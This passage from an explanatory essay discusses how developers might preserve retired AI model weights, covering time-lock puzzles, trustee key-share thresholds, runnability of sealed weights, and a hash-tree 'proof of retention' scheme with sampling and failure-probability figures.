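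Anthropic's promise to preserve weights may end with the company, but a published time-lock puzzle can still be solved after its maker is gone. A lock that depends on trustees works only as long as they keep running it, and one such system, drand's fastnet chain, has already closed.

Once the weights open, the reader still has to run the model. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, takes up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup has at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla calls the model open but not runnable by most people who hold it. Hardware this powerful should get cheaper during a long delay, but old software tends to stop working. Kimi K3's weights are also stored in a compact format that uses four bits per number, with a shared scale for each group of numbers, and a future reader would need a description of that format to interpret them.

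Archivists keep old programs working by testing them on new machines and repairing what breaks, but they can't do this with code inside a sealed bundle. The developer could instead publish the code unsealed, along with a tiny model of the same design, so that archivists could check every few years that the tiny model still runs. Publishing the code would reveal how the sealed model works, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

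How much harm a late opening does depends on why the weights were locked. A historian loses little if a model from 2026 becomes readable in 2040 instead of 2031, but users who wanted a favourite model back may no longer care by then. If a model's own interests matter, as Anthropic thinks possible, losing the weights permanently might be an irreparable harm.

### Proving that a file still exists

A lost copy won't be replaced unless someone notices it is gone. A 2026 proposal for *proof of retention* would have developers regularly publish evidence that they still hold the weights of retired models. Outsiders could check the evidence without seeing the weights, and developers would not have to give anyone else a copy.

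The method relies on a fingerprint that the developer registers when it stores the file. For a file in four pieces, A, B, C and D, one way to make the fingerprint is:

1. Hash each piece to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. Hash *a* and *b* together to get *e*, then hash *c* and *d* together to get *f*.
3. Hash *e* and *f* together. The result is the fingerprint.

If a checker later asks for piece C, the developer sends C along with *d* and *e*. The checker hashes C to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *f*, then combines *e* with *f* and compares the result with the fingerprint. A developer that had lost C could not make a substitute that passed this check.

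With a real file, the checker tests a random sample. A 2-terabyte bundle contains about 490 million pieces of 4 kilobytes. If 1% of them are missing, a sample of 460 pieces has a 99% chance of including at least one that the developer can't produce. The whole proof is about 2.3 megabytes. The sample has to be unpredictable, or a developer could keep only the pieces it expected to be asked for. One of drand's random numbers would work well, since neither the developer nor the checker can choose it.

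A random sample can easily miss a much smaller loss. To address this, developers can store the file with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to rebuild the file when a small part is missing. The sample then only needs to detect losses too large for the code to repair. If the file is encrypted, the published pieces reveal nothing about the weights. For unencrypted weights, developers can use other techniques to prove they have the pieces without showing them.

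By the proposal's estimate, storing a model with spare copies for thirty years would cost about $10,000, well under 0.1% of the cost of training it. The cryptography already exists, but the proof shows only that the file matches the fingerprint, so a developer could register a file of zeros and keep it for decades. An independent auditor would need to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belonged to the real model. The developer could also register the fingerprint on the day it launched the model, when outsiders can still record the model's answers for later comparison.

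For sealed weights, the proof covers the encrypted file but not the key. It can't show that the lock contains the right key, that the trustees still have their shares, that anyone will do the squarings or that no other, readable copy exists. Anyone who has downloaded a public encrypted file can hash it and compare the result with the fingerprint, so proofs from the developer matter mainly when the developer holds the only copies.

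### Each precaution raises the other risk

The main defence against a puzzle being opened early is a larger *t*, but this also makes solvers with slower hardware wait longer. A puzzle designed to give only one year of protection against the 2-nanosecond chip would take an FPGA 33 years to open.

With trustees, the threshold involves a similar choice. Suppose each of eight trustees has a 10% chance of leaking its share during the delay and a 10% chance of disappearing, and that they act independently:

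| Shares needed | Chance of early opening | Chance of failed release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 3.8% | 0.002% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 5 of 8 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.002% | 3.8% |
| 7 of 8 | Under 0.0001% | 19% |

A developer worried about misuse might choose a threshold of six, while one that mainly wanted to preserve the model might choose three or four. The threshold can also change during the delay. If most of the harm from early opening would come in the first year, the trustees could start with a threshold of six and later replace their shares with new ones that need only four.

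Adding trustees can reduce both risks. With the same 10% chances, a threshold of 10 out of 19 cuts the chance of each failure to about 1 in 250,000. This assumes the trustees fail independently, but a shared software bug, a new law or a break in the cryptography could affect all 19 at once.

A developer can protect against nearly every kind of failed release by keeping a readable copy of the weights in a vault and publishing it if the lock doesn't open. That copy would also be the easiest way to read the weights early, and the developer could use it at any time without solving the time-lock puzzle.
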